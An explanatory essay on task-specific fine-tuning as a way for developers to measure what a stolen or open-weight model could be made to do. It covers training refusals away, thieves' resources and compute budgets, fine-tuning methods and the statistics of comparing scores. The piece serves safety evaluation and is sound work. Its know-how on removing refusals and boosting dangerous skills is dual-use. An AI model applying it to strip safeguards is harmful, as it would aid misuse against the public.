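# Task-specific fine-tuning as a test of what a stolen AI model could be made to do

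## What task-specific fine-tuning is and why it is used in safety tests

Task-specific fine-tuning (TSFT) is a method for finding out how capable an AI model could become at a particular task. A tester trains a copy of the model further on examples of the task, then measures how well the copy does on new examples. In safety work, the task is dangerous or a close stand-in for something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software or working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Testers use TSFT because ordinary testing doesn't show how capable a model could become if someone were free to train it further. A thief who has copied a model from a company's computers could do this, as could anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one that its developer has published for all to use.

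METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious actor could fine-tune gpt-oss, an open-weight model, past the danger levels in OpenAI's own policy. The abbreviation TSFT, for task-specific fine-tuning, comes from a post by Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, called *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025). OpenAI had already promised to test models fine-tuned for a particular misuse in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy on catastrophic risks.

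### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the model on an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next attempt closer, repeating this a huge number of times. The first stage, pre-training, uses a vast amount of text to give the model broad knowledge and general skills. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and can also continue training it from where the developer stopped.

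Fine-tuning is this kind of further training, on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Chess is a harmless example. A general model's pre-training text includes a good deal of chess, so the model can apply the rules and solve some puzzles when a user types in a position and asks for the winning move. Someone can make a task-specific version by training a copy of the model on several thousand solved puzzles. The copy is then tested on held-out tasks, which are puzzles that were not in the training set, because a model can score well on its training puzzles by memorizing the answers. If the copy solves many more of the held-out puzzles than the original did, it has become better at solving puzzles, and a few thousand examples were enough because the model did not have to learn chess from scratch.

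Developers also use fine-tuning for safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes how developers teach a model after pre-training to refuse harmful requests, which means declining them and perhaps explaining why. Suppose the developer of the chess-playing model worries about cheating in online tournaments and trains it to refuse all chess puzzles. Its score on a puzzle test drops to about zero, and the tester learns nothing about how well it plays. Someone who can change the weights can also train the refusals away, because they are only a pattern in the weights, like everything else the model has learned.

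### What a dangerous-capability test tries to establish

In a dangerous-capability test, the tester chooses tasks that represent the abilities a criminal or hostile state would need, and tries to get the model to score highly on them. Beforehand, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy requires stronger security or safeguards, and ties that threshold to a score. Shah and colleagues explain that developers typically use such tests to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary abilities, and that the model therefore needs no special protection.

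An argument of this form is only as good as the testers' effort to get dangerous work out of the model. Shah and colleagues call it naive to infer, without further support, that no outsider can succeed where a company's own experts failed, because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. A high score on a well-made test shows that the model has the ability, however the tester got that score, but a low score may mean only that the tester asked badly.

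Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Many ways of doing this don't change the model's weights. A tester can write clearer instructions, put worked examples in the prompt or let the model try several times. They can also build scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. For chess, the scaffolding might be a program that displays the board after each candidate move, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the pieces itself.

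Prompting can miss much of what a model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, although the models could give better ones. Greenblatt and colleagues knew of no rigorous account of this difference, so they informally distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to answer as a grandmaster would, but it could not include the solution.

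It is therefore hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may exist that no one has found. Their definition also leaves out, as they point out, abilities that the model shows under no reasonable prompt but that a little fine-tuning would bring out. Someone with the weights can exploit those abilities, even though a customer who can only type into a chat window can't use them. TSFT is an attempt to measure these abilities.

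A test always leaves some elicitation gap, which is the difference between the score it obtained and the score a stronger method would have obtained from the same model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. The same caution applies to TSFT, because a task-specific version shows what one team achieved with one set of training data, and a better-equipped team might get further.

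### The versions of one model

When a company reports a score for "the model" on a dangerous task, readers first need to know which version it tested. The table lists the main versions from weakest to strongest, continuing the example of the model that declines chess puzzles.

| Version | What the tester does | Whom it stands for | What happens on the chess test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Tests the model as customers receive it | An ordinary user | It declines nearly every puzzle |
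| Helpful-only model | Removes the refusals, or uses a version that never learned them, and adds no training in the domain | A user who has found a way round the refusals, or a thief who has removed them and done nothing else | It answers with the chess skill of a general model |
| Either of these with good prompts and scaffolding | Leaves the weights alone and adds careful instructions, repeated attempts and tools | A skilled and patient user, or a thief who runs the model without training it for the task | The helpful-only model answers after checking its moves on a board program |
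| Task-specific version | Trains a copy on the task, ideally without refusals and with the same tools | Someone who holds the weights and has the data, hardware and skill to train them | It answers after training on thousands of solved puzzles |

The ranking usually holds but can fail in particular cases. If a model hardly ever refuses, its released and helpful-only versions are practically equivalent. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used the released version of o3 as a baseline for hacking tasks because it refused only 0.7% of the time. For biology, they used a helpful-only o3 as an upper estimate of what someone could get by tricking the released model or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. One version can therefore represent several kinds of people, and readers need to know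 which kind the tester had in mind.

Fine-tuning does not guarantee the best performance either. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it recovered less of a model's hidden ability when the example answers were often wrong, however many examples the model saw. A chess model trained on a book full of misprinted solutions would have the same problem. They also note that fine-tuning alone does not show how much a model would gain from tools or scaffolding. A fine-tuned chess model without a board program could well lose to a model that has one but was not fine-tuned, so a serious attempt to find the upper limit of a model's ability uses both fine-tuning and tools.

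Which version of a model a developer should test depends on what outsiders will be able to do with it. If customers can use the model only through the company's servers and cannot train it, careful prompting and scaffolding of a version that does not refuse will show nearly the worst they could do. If the company sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can also train the model, subject to the company's checks on their data, so the test should include training under those checks. Someone who has the weights can train the model without any such checks. OpenAI states in its 2025 policy that testers should match their methods to the expected level of access, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release. The same reasoning applies to theft, because a thief would have the same weights as someone who downloaded a released model.

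OpenAI's 2023 policy came closer to the case of a stolen model. OpenAI wanted to find the "worst known case" by testing versions of the model tailored to a misuse and with no safeguards, and it used the resulting risk level to decide how heavily to guard the model. I find this the clearest statement of what the method is for.

Testing the released model helps a company decide whether to open its service to the public. To judge how well it should protect the weights, the company can test a task-specific version, which gives evidence of how useful the weights would be to a thief.

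### Malicious fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a broader term, malicious fine-tuning (MFT), for their study of gpt-oss. It covers both training that disables refusals and training that raises ability in a dangerous domain. TSFT is only the second kind. A developer who starts from a helpful-only model can do TSFT without removing refusals, whereas MFT on a released model normally involves both kinds of training.

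The difference affects how one reads a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the released chess model solves 0 puzzles out of 100 because it declines them all, that its helpful-only version solves 30, and that the task-specific version solves 55. Malicious fine-tuning as a whole has raised the score by 55. Of this, 30 points come from the end of the refusals and reflect chess that the model could play all along, while the other 25 come from the training on puzzles:

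55 − 0 = (30 − 0) + (55 − 30)

Readers cannot separate the two parts using only the scores from before and after fine-tuning. A report also needs to include a score for the helpful-only model, as the intermediate stage, with the same prompts and tools used for all three measurements.

The word "malicious" describes the person the developer is imitating. The training itself may look innocent. Wallace and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model for general science or ordinary cybersecurity skills can also produce dangerous abilities as a by-product.

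### Two meanings of "uplift"

Safety reports often describe their findings as "uplift", a word with two easily confused meanings. One is the rise in a model's own test score after fine-tuning or another enhancement, such as the 25 points in the chess example. This is better called capability gain. The other is human uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than without it.

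*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents inconsistent uses of the word "uplift". Most organisations it covers use the word for changes in people's performance, but a 2024 OpenAI document used it for changes in performance from one model version to another. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI nevertheless use it in the first sense when they explain the company's danger threshold for biology, where they write of uplift to novices.

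Capability gain and human uplift need different experiments. To measure capability gain, a tester gives the same tasks to a model before and after training. To measure human uplift, researchers recruit people, assign them at random to work with or without the model, and compare the groups. With the chess model that solves 55 puzzles, a beginner who copies its answers goes from solving almost none to about 55, while a grandmaster gains nothing, even though the model's capability gain is the same in both cases. Club players fall in between, and the model helps only those who can tell its good moves from its bad ones.

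Trials in biology show that how much a model helps novices depends on the setting. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the published trials in a table. In one 2026 study, 57 novices worked on computer-based tasks, and access to models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 made them 4.16 times as accurate. In another 2026 study, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory with models from mid-2025. The researchers found no significant uplift on their main measure and a modest benefit at intermediate steps. The two studies used models of about the same generation, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the models, since good written advice doesn't replace hands-on practice. Both trials are too old to settle how much the models of late 2026 can help a novice.

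TSFT measures capability gain, but developers' thresholds are not always defined that way. In OpenAI's 2025 policy, the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry requires the model to give novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The "High" threshold for cybersecurity is largely about what the model can do itself, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. If a task-specific version carries out such an attack in a realistic test, it has come close to meeting the cybersecurity definition directly. Answering biology questions better than before is not enough to meet the biology definition, because someone still has to show what a novice could do with the answers.

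## What a thief with a model's weights can do

A developer that uses a task-specific version of its model to decide how closely to guard the weights assumes that a thief would want to train the model for a particular job, would be able to, and would get about as far as the developer's own testers did. The first assumption is fairly safe. How far a thief would get depends on who they are and what resources they have left after the theft.

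### A user, a fine-tuning customer and a holder of the weights

Most people use a model through its developer's service and can only prompt it. Every request passes through machines where the developer can record, screen or refuse it, and the developer can close the account if it objects to the requests.

A fine-tuning service gives customers more freedom. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the provider. The weights never leave the provider's computers. The provider decides which models and training methods to offer, and it can inspect the data before training and the model afterwards. Little about these checks is public. A thread on OpenAI's community forum describes a training job that failed "during moderation eval refusals_v3", which suggests that OpenAI tests whether a customer's finished model still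 refuses the requests it should.

The provider can also stop offering fine-tuning altogether, as OpenAI is doing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start doing so as of May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI stopped new training jobs for customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, that will happen on October 23, 2026. OpenAI does not mention misuse in the notice, so the notice is not evidence that the closure is a safety measure.

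Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Microsoft offered to keep training GPT-4o for customers who had begun fine-tuning it on Microsoft's platform by March 31, 2026, and the software vendor Tessl reports that businesses can still fine-tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon. So a developer that wants to know what its customers could train has to look at every company that hosts its models.

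Someone who holds a copy of the weights needs none of these services. The table compares what each of the three can control.

| | User of the service | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, only examples in the prompt | Their own examples, if they pass the provider's checks | Anything they can get |
| Training objective | No say | A choice among the methods on offer | Free choice |
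| Number of attempts | As many as the price and usage limits allow | As many as the price and usage limits allow | As many as their hardware and patience allow |
| Monitoring | The developer can see every request | The provider can see the data, the finished model and every request | The developer sees nothing |
| Withdrawal of access | The developer can close the account or retire the model | The provider can delete the trained model or end the service | Nobody can recall the copy |

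Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe the same imbalance for open-weight models in *A Few Steps Further*. The developer has one chance to build in protection, before release, and the attacker then chooses the data, the objective and how long to train.

### Why the thief would train, and what that takes

A developer can't stop a thief by closing an account, because the thief doesn't need one to use the model. The filters that screen requests are usually separate programs on the developer's computers, so they aren't copied with the weights. The stolen model will still refuse some requests, but the thief can train it not to. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, likewise judged it eminently feasible to abuse a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring".

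Once the refusals are gone, the thief has a helpful-only model. Good prompts and scaffolding are the easiest way to improve on it, and a sensible thief would try them first. An ordinary customer who has found a way round the refusals can do much the same without stealing anything, but having the weights also lets the thief change the model itself. A group that has spent months getting the weights has good reason to do a little more work and train the model for the task it stole them for, since the training helps in every later use.

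Some thieves would not fine-tune the model for a specific task. They might only want to sell or publish the weights, or the model might already do what they need. A helpful-only model with good tools is a better test of what these thieves could do, although a buyer could still do the fine-tuning.

RAND names only two things a thief needs to use stolen weights. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At four tokens to three words, a million words would cost under seven dollars. The per-token price doesn't show the cost of getting started, since a model with terabytes of weights needs many chips just to load. The second is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights,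 because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might also work it out from the weights.

Training a model usually takes more memory than running it, so the thief needs more or better hardware. They also need people who can keep a large training job stable and notice when it is going wrong. Finally, they need examples of the task and a way to score the model's attempts.

Scoring the model's answers may be the hardest of these requirements, and the difficulty varies greatly by field. A program can instantly check the answer to a chess puzzle. Hacking is often similar, because an attempt to break into a practice computer either works or it doesn't. In biology, a wrong answer may look right to everyone except a specialist, and a full check may take weeks of laboratory work. A thief with plenty of chips but no biologists would therefore find it much easier to train the model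 for hacking than for biology.

### Who could steal the weights

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into a single operation. The table follows the definitions in RAND's earlier report, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. The budgets are upper limits.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
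|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with far less money and much better access | $1 million | Large criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
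| 4. Standard state operations | A hundred people with varied skills, for a year, with state support | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5. Top-priority state operations | A thousand people, for years, with state support | $1 billion | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

Five security levels match the five classes of attacker. A company at level 3 can probably keep out a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee. For level 5, RAND says only that it is plausible to claim that a company could stop most top-priority state operations.

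Who could steal the weights depends on the company's defences. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight are probably feasible only for states. The rest are within reach of at least some criminals or insiders if the target is an average technology company with ordinary security. The experts disagreed about how feasible many of the methods are for states, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, so a company with only level 3 security has little reason to expect to keep its weights from a state that wants them.

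RAND's budgets cover only the theft, and a group that can steal a model may lack the skill or money to fine-tune it. A disloyal researcher may know how to do it but have no money for chips. A crime syndicate may have money and hackers, but nobody who has trained a large model. States are the most likely to have both the skill and the money, so they best fit the assumptions behind a task-specific test. Criminals and insiders fit those assumptions better if they pass the weights on to someone with a training team.

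Publicly documented leaks of weights are rare. In 2024, RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be taken back. It cites press reports about a Meta language model that leaked online in early 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Any such count would miss thefts that stayed secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

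The leak of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 appears to have given outsiders access to the model rather than its weights. Anthropic had held the model back from general release because of its hacking abilities, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune's (2026) account of Bloomberg's reporting, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

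All of this describes people using a running model, and none of it suggests that they had a copy of the weights. If that is right, the group had an ordinary user's access, but without permission. They could send prompts but not retrain the model, and Anthropic could cut off their access once it learned how they had got in.

When a company deliberately releases an open-weight model, thousands of hobbyists and researchers can build on each other's work. A stolen model would start with one holder or a few. They would probably have more resources than the typical downloader, since they had to get past a company's security, but secrecy would cut them off from public help. The difference between theft and release disappears if the thief posts the weights online, as happened with Meta's model.

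### What a million dollars of computing buys

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. How much computing that buys depends on the rental price, usually quoted for one hour on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, 2026, according to a customer notice described in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

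$1,000,000 ÷ $4.50 per GPU-hour ≈ 222,000 GPU-hours

That is enough to run about 310 chips continuously for a month, or about 25 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one chip running for a year. A budget just under $10 million, the top of the seven-figure range, buys about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or 250 GPU-years.

H100 rental prices vary widely between providers. The rental company Spheron advertises $2.39 an hour, while the consultancy IntuitionLabs lists $3.99 at two of Spheron's competitors and $6.88 for Amazon's on-demand service. At these prices, a million dollars buys between 145,000 and 418,000 GPU-hours.

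A thief who wants to stay out of a cloud company's records could buy the chips. Spheron puts the price of one at $25,000 to $35,000, so a million dollars buys between 28 and 40, before the cost of servers and electricity. Running constantly for a year, they would supply roughly 250,000 to 350,000 GPU-hours, so a patient thief loses little by buying instead of renting.

Building a leading model from scratch costs far more than this. RAND cites estimates of thousands of GPU-years and $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A million dollars is a little over one per cent of GPT-4's cost and about half a per cent of Gemini Ultra's. GPU-years are a rougher measure of cost than dollars, because newer chips do more work per hour. A thief who steals the model avoids nearly all of that expense, and can buy a good deal of further training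 with a sum far too small to have built it.

A million dollars is a small sum for a state. It is a tenth of the upper budget that RAND gives for a standard state operation, and a thousandth of the upper budget for a top-priority one. For a crime syndicate, it would equal the most that RAND expects the group to spend on the theft itself. The price of chips would therefore deter some criminals but hardly any government, and a government that failed would more likely have lacked skilled staff or good data than money.

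### How far the developer's test resembles the thief

The test may overstate what a thief could do, because the developer starts with large advantages. Its staff built the model and know which training methods suit it. They have working software, a record of earlier failures, and more chips than most criminals could rent. They can hire specialists to write training examples and grade the model's answers. A small group with the weights and a rented cluster might spend its whole budget repeating mistakes the developer made years ago.

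A thief can make up part of that difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the techniques used to make a model can be inferred from its weights. Other methods can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, and former employees take them to new jobs. Someone who has already bribed an employee for the weights could well ask for the training methods too.

The test may also understate what a thief could do, most obviously because it ends. A developer's testers have to report before the company decides how to protect the model, and that may leave them only a few weeks. A thief can keep the copy for years and go back to it whenever a better technique appears. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Two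 years contain three such halvings:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If that pace held for fine-tuning, a million dollars of computing would do as much in two years as eight million does today. It may well not hold, because the figure describes the training of whole models, and fine-tuning for one task may improve faster or more slowly. A thief also can't count on chips becoming cheaper to rent. IntuitionLabs found that Lambda, another rental company, had raised its hourly H100 price from $2.99 in 2025 to $3.99 in October 2026. The stolen model would also become outdated while the thief waited, and within two years anyone might be able to download a better one.

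Either the thief or the developer could have the better data. A developer usually trains and tests on stand-ins for the dangerous task, because it doesn't want to collect data on the real task and often can't do so legally. A state with a secret weapons programme may have decades of its own laboratory records, including failures that were never published. A criminal group has notes from real break-ins and can try the model on real targets. These thieves would train the model on the task itself and find out whether its advice works. Most thieves have no such data and would have to rely on public material that the developer can also use.

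These arguments rest on what each side probably has, so we can't tell from them how large the mismatch is, but its direction seems to depend on the thief. A developer's task-specific score is probably too high an estimate for a crime syndicate that has never trained a large model, and may well be too low for a state laboratory with its own records and several years to work.

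## How a task-specific version is trained and tested

A crime syndicate and a state laboratory would get different results from the same stolen model, so a developer has to decide which kind of attacker to imitate before training. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests, one of its most urgent requests was that OpenAI state how much computing, expertise and data it assumed the attacker had. Without such a statement, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a small training budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also considers an attacker's resources when it tests models, according to its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

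### Choosing the task and dividing it up

Next, the tester needs a stand-in for the dangerous task. Testers usually pick a step the threat depends on and find a harmless task that requires the same skill. For example, a biologist could put one mistake into the written instructions for an ordinary laboratory procedure and ask the model to find it. The answers are fairly easy to grade, and anyone doing laboratory work has to be able to find mistakes.

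The tester then divides the tasks into training, validation and held-out sets. The model learns from the training set. The tester uses the validation set to compare settings and decide when to stop training, and saves the held-out set for the final score. METR (2024) recommends a similar division in its elicitation guidelines, with evaluators making all their improvements on one set of tasks and then running the model on another.

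Testers can divide tasks randomly between the training and test sets if the tasks are unrelated. If the biologist has written ten questions about one procedure, all ten should go into the same set, or the model will be trained on procedures that are also in the test. Testers can also divide tasks by difficulty. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on easier competition challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. A low score is then harder to interpret, since the model may have learned the easier tasks but be unable to apply the skill to harder ones.

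### Starting from a model that does not refuse

The tester trains a copy of the helpful-only model, so that training only has to teach the task and not remove refusals too. Starting from the released model could also waste effort, because a refused attempt gives no information about which approaches to the task work.

METR's 2024 guidelines class refusals as "spurious" failures, meaning ones that a little training or a bug fix would remove on almost any task. Other spurious failures include wrongly claiming to have no internet access, or doing half the work and suggesting that someone else finish it. METR advises evaluators to correct these failures even in the final test, but to count failures caused by, for example, bad reasoning about a difficult concept. It calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall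 neatly into these classes. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts, especially where a vague answer could be either a polite refusal or a sign of ignorance.

The tester still needs a score for the released model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for testing models both with and without their safeguards. Testing with safeguards shows whether they work, and testing without them shows how much risk would remain if they failed.

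### Learning from examples or from scores

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,<ₜ ; θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and N for the number of training examples. The i-th example consists of a task, xᵢ, and a good answer to it, yᵢ. The t-th token of that answer is yᵢ,ₜ, and yᵢ,<ₜ stands for all the tokens before it. The expression p(…) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the correct next token, given the task and the answer so far. The inner sum, Σₜ, runs over the tokens of one answer, the outer sum, Σᵢ, runs over the examples, and log is the natural logarithm. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to its answer's sum. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11, so the loss falls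 as the model's answers come to resemble the examples.

Reinforcement learning needs no model answers, only a way to score the model's own attempts. The training program adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(θ ‖ θ₀)

Here x is a task from the training set and y is an attempt at it by the model with weights θ. R(x, y) is the reward, which might be 1 for finding the mistake in the procedure and 0 for missing it. E is the average over all tasks and attempts. In the optional last term, KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it had with its starting weights, θ₀. The tester chooses β, which sets the penalty for moving away, and a β of zero removes the penalty.

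The model may try each task several times, and the program then makes attempts like the more successful ones more likely. If the model finds the mistake in two attempts out of eight, the program can reinforce what it did in those two. The model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts fail, so reinforcement learning works poorly on tasks far beyond the model's ability. The scorer also has to be reliable, because a model rewarded for exploiting flaws in the scoring will get better at exploiting them.

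Supervised fine-tuning suits tasks for which experts can write a reasonable number of good answers. Reinforcement learning suits tasks where checking an answer is much easier than writing one, as in many hacking exercises. If the biologist has only an answer key, the model can be rewarded for matching it and left to work out its own reasoning. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that models might do better with "inhuman strategies" than by copying people, so imitation may also hold a model back. Testers can combine the two methods, training on examples until the model sometimes succeeds and then switching to rewards.

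### A cheaper way to change the weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix, W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

where W′ is the matrix that the adapted model uses. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The tester chooses r, called the rank, and α, which sets the size of the addition. Training changes only A and B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, the saving is large:

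Full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers to train
LoRA: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers to train

LoRA trains 0.8% as many numbers as full fine-tuning here. It reduces computing much less, because the model still has to process every example with all its weights. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's computing at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning. LoRA reduces memory use by a larger proportion, because the training program doesn't have to store working data for updating the frozen weights.

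*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. It did worse when applied only to a model's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to the others. *Structure Over Scale*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, documents reinforcement-learning runs in which performance collapsed once the rank passed a threshold. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so equal scores on one test don't guarantee equal behaviour elsewhere. A tester who wants to find the highest score a well-funded thief could reach should therefore also try full fine-tuning at least once.

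### Deciding when to stop

During training, the tester saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and runs each on the validation tasks. The score usually rises at first, but it may later level off or fall as the model starts to memorize its training examples, so the tester keeps the checkpoint with the best score. The same score can guide the choice of rank, learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and other settings. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tried four LoRA settings for each combination of model and dataset and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which gave them 20 candidates per combination.

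The best of many validation scores is partly due to luck. Suppose ten checkpoints can each solve half of all tasks of this kind. If their results on 40 validation tasks were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 62%. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability, so the tester runs the chosen checkpoint on the held-out tasks and reports that result instead.

Chance also affects training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. This range describes compliance, and skill may vary more or less. A thief could train several copies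 and keep the best, so a tester who trains only one may underestimate what the stolen model could be made to do.

### The final test

The chosen version attempts the held-out tasks with whatever tools the imagined thief would have. The tester also sets an inference budget, which limits the tokens and attempts the model may use on each task. In a case study of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, METR (2024) allowed 500,000 tokens per task, which was meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Scores had stopped rising by that point. A tighter limit could have made a slow but capable model look incapable. A tester can also publish scores at several budgets to show whether a thief could get a better result with more computing.

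The testers then give the same tasks, tools and budget to the released model, the helpful-only model and the best prompted version. The best prompted version is normally the helpful-only model with the best instructions, worked examples and scaffolding the testers could find using the training and validation tasks. If only the task-specific version gets ten attempts per task, the comparison measures the effect of the extra attempts as well as the training.

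With these scores, the tester can divide the total gain as in the chess example, into a part from removing refusals and a part from added ability:

score(TSFT) − score(released) = [score(helpful-only) − score(released)] + [score(TSFT) − score(helpful-only)]

The division depends on how cleanly the developer removed the model's refusals to make the helpful-only version. If removing them damaged the model's reasoning, the first part is too small and the second may include repairing that damage. The second part can also include ordinary improvements in persistence or tool use, which help a thief as much as improvements in biology would.

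### An example with 40 tasks

Suppose a tester has 40 held-out procedures, each with one mistake to find, and gets the following invented results.

| Version | Mistakes found | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4.7 points |
| Helpful-only | 14 of 40 | 35% | 7.5 points |
| Best prompting | 18 of 40 | 45% | 7.9 points |
| TSFT | 24 of 40 | 60% | 7.7 points |

The total gain of 50 points divides evenly:

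60 − 10 = (35 − 10) + (60 − 35) = 25 + 25

Someone who can only prompt the helpful-only model could get 10 of the 25 points of ability. Task-specific fine-tuning adds the other 15 points, which are the best estimate of how much a thief with the skill to train the model gains from having its weights.

That estimate is very uncertain. The standard error shows roughly how far a score would typically stray from its true value if the tester drew another 40 tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. For a score p on n tasks, with each answer simply right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the tester treats two results as independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

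√(0.60 × 0.40/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) ≈ 0.11, or 11 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about −7 to +37 points. The data are compatible with a huge advantage for fine-tuning and with none at all. With 400 tasks and the same percentages, the error shrinks to 3.5 points:

√(0.60 × 0.40/400 + 0.45 × 0.55/400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The interval now runs from about 8 to 22 points, so chance in the choice of tasks no longer explains the lead. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, describes a function that estimates how many tasks a test needs. By the standard approximation, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point difference needs about 170 tasks if the results are independent.

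The two results in the example are not independent, because both versions attempted the same tasks, some of which are hard for both and some easy for both. The tester can therefore compare the versions task by task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) made such paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is close to that of a single model's score. In the example, pairing would reduce the standard error of the difference from 11 points to just under 8.

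Even with pairing, a test of this size is too small to reliably tell a real difference from chance. Suppose both versions found 16 of the mistakes, the task-specific version alone found another 8, and the prompted version alone found 2. The comparison then depends on the 10 tasks where the versions differed, and ten tosses of a fair coin would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time.

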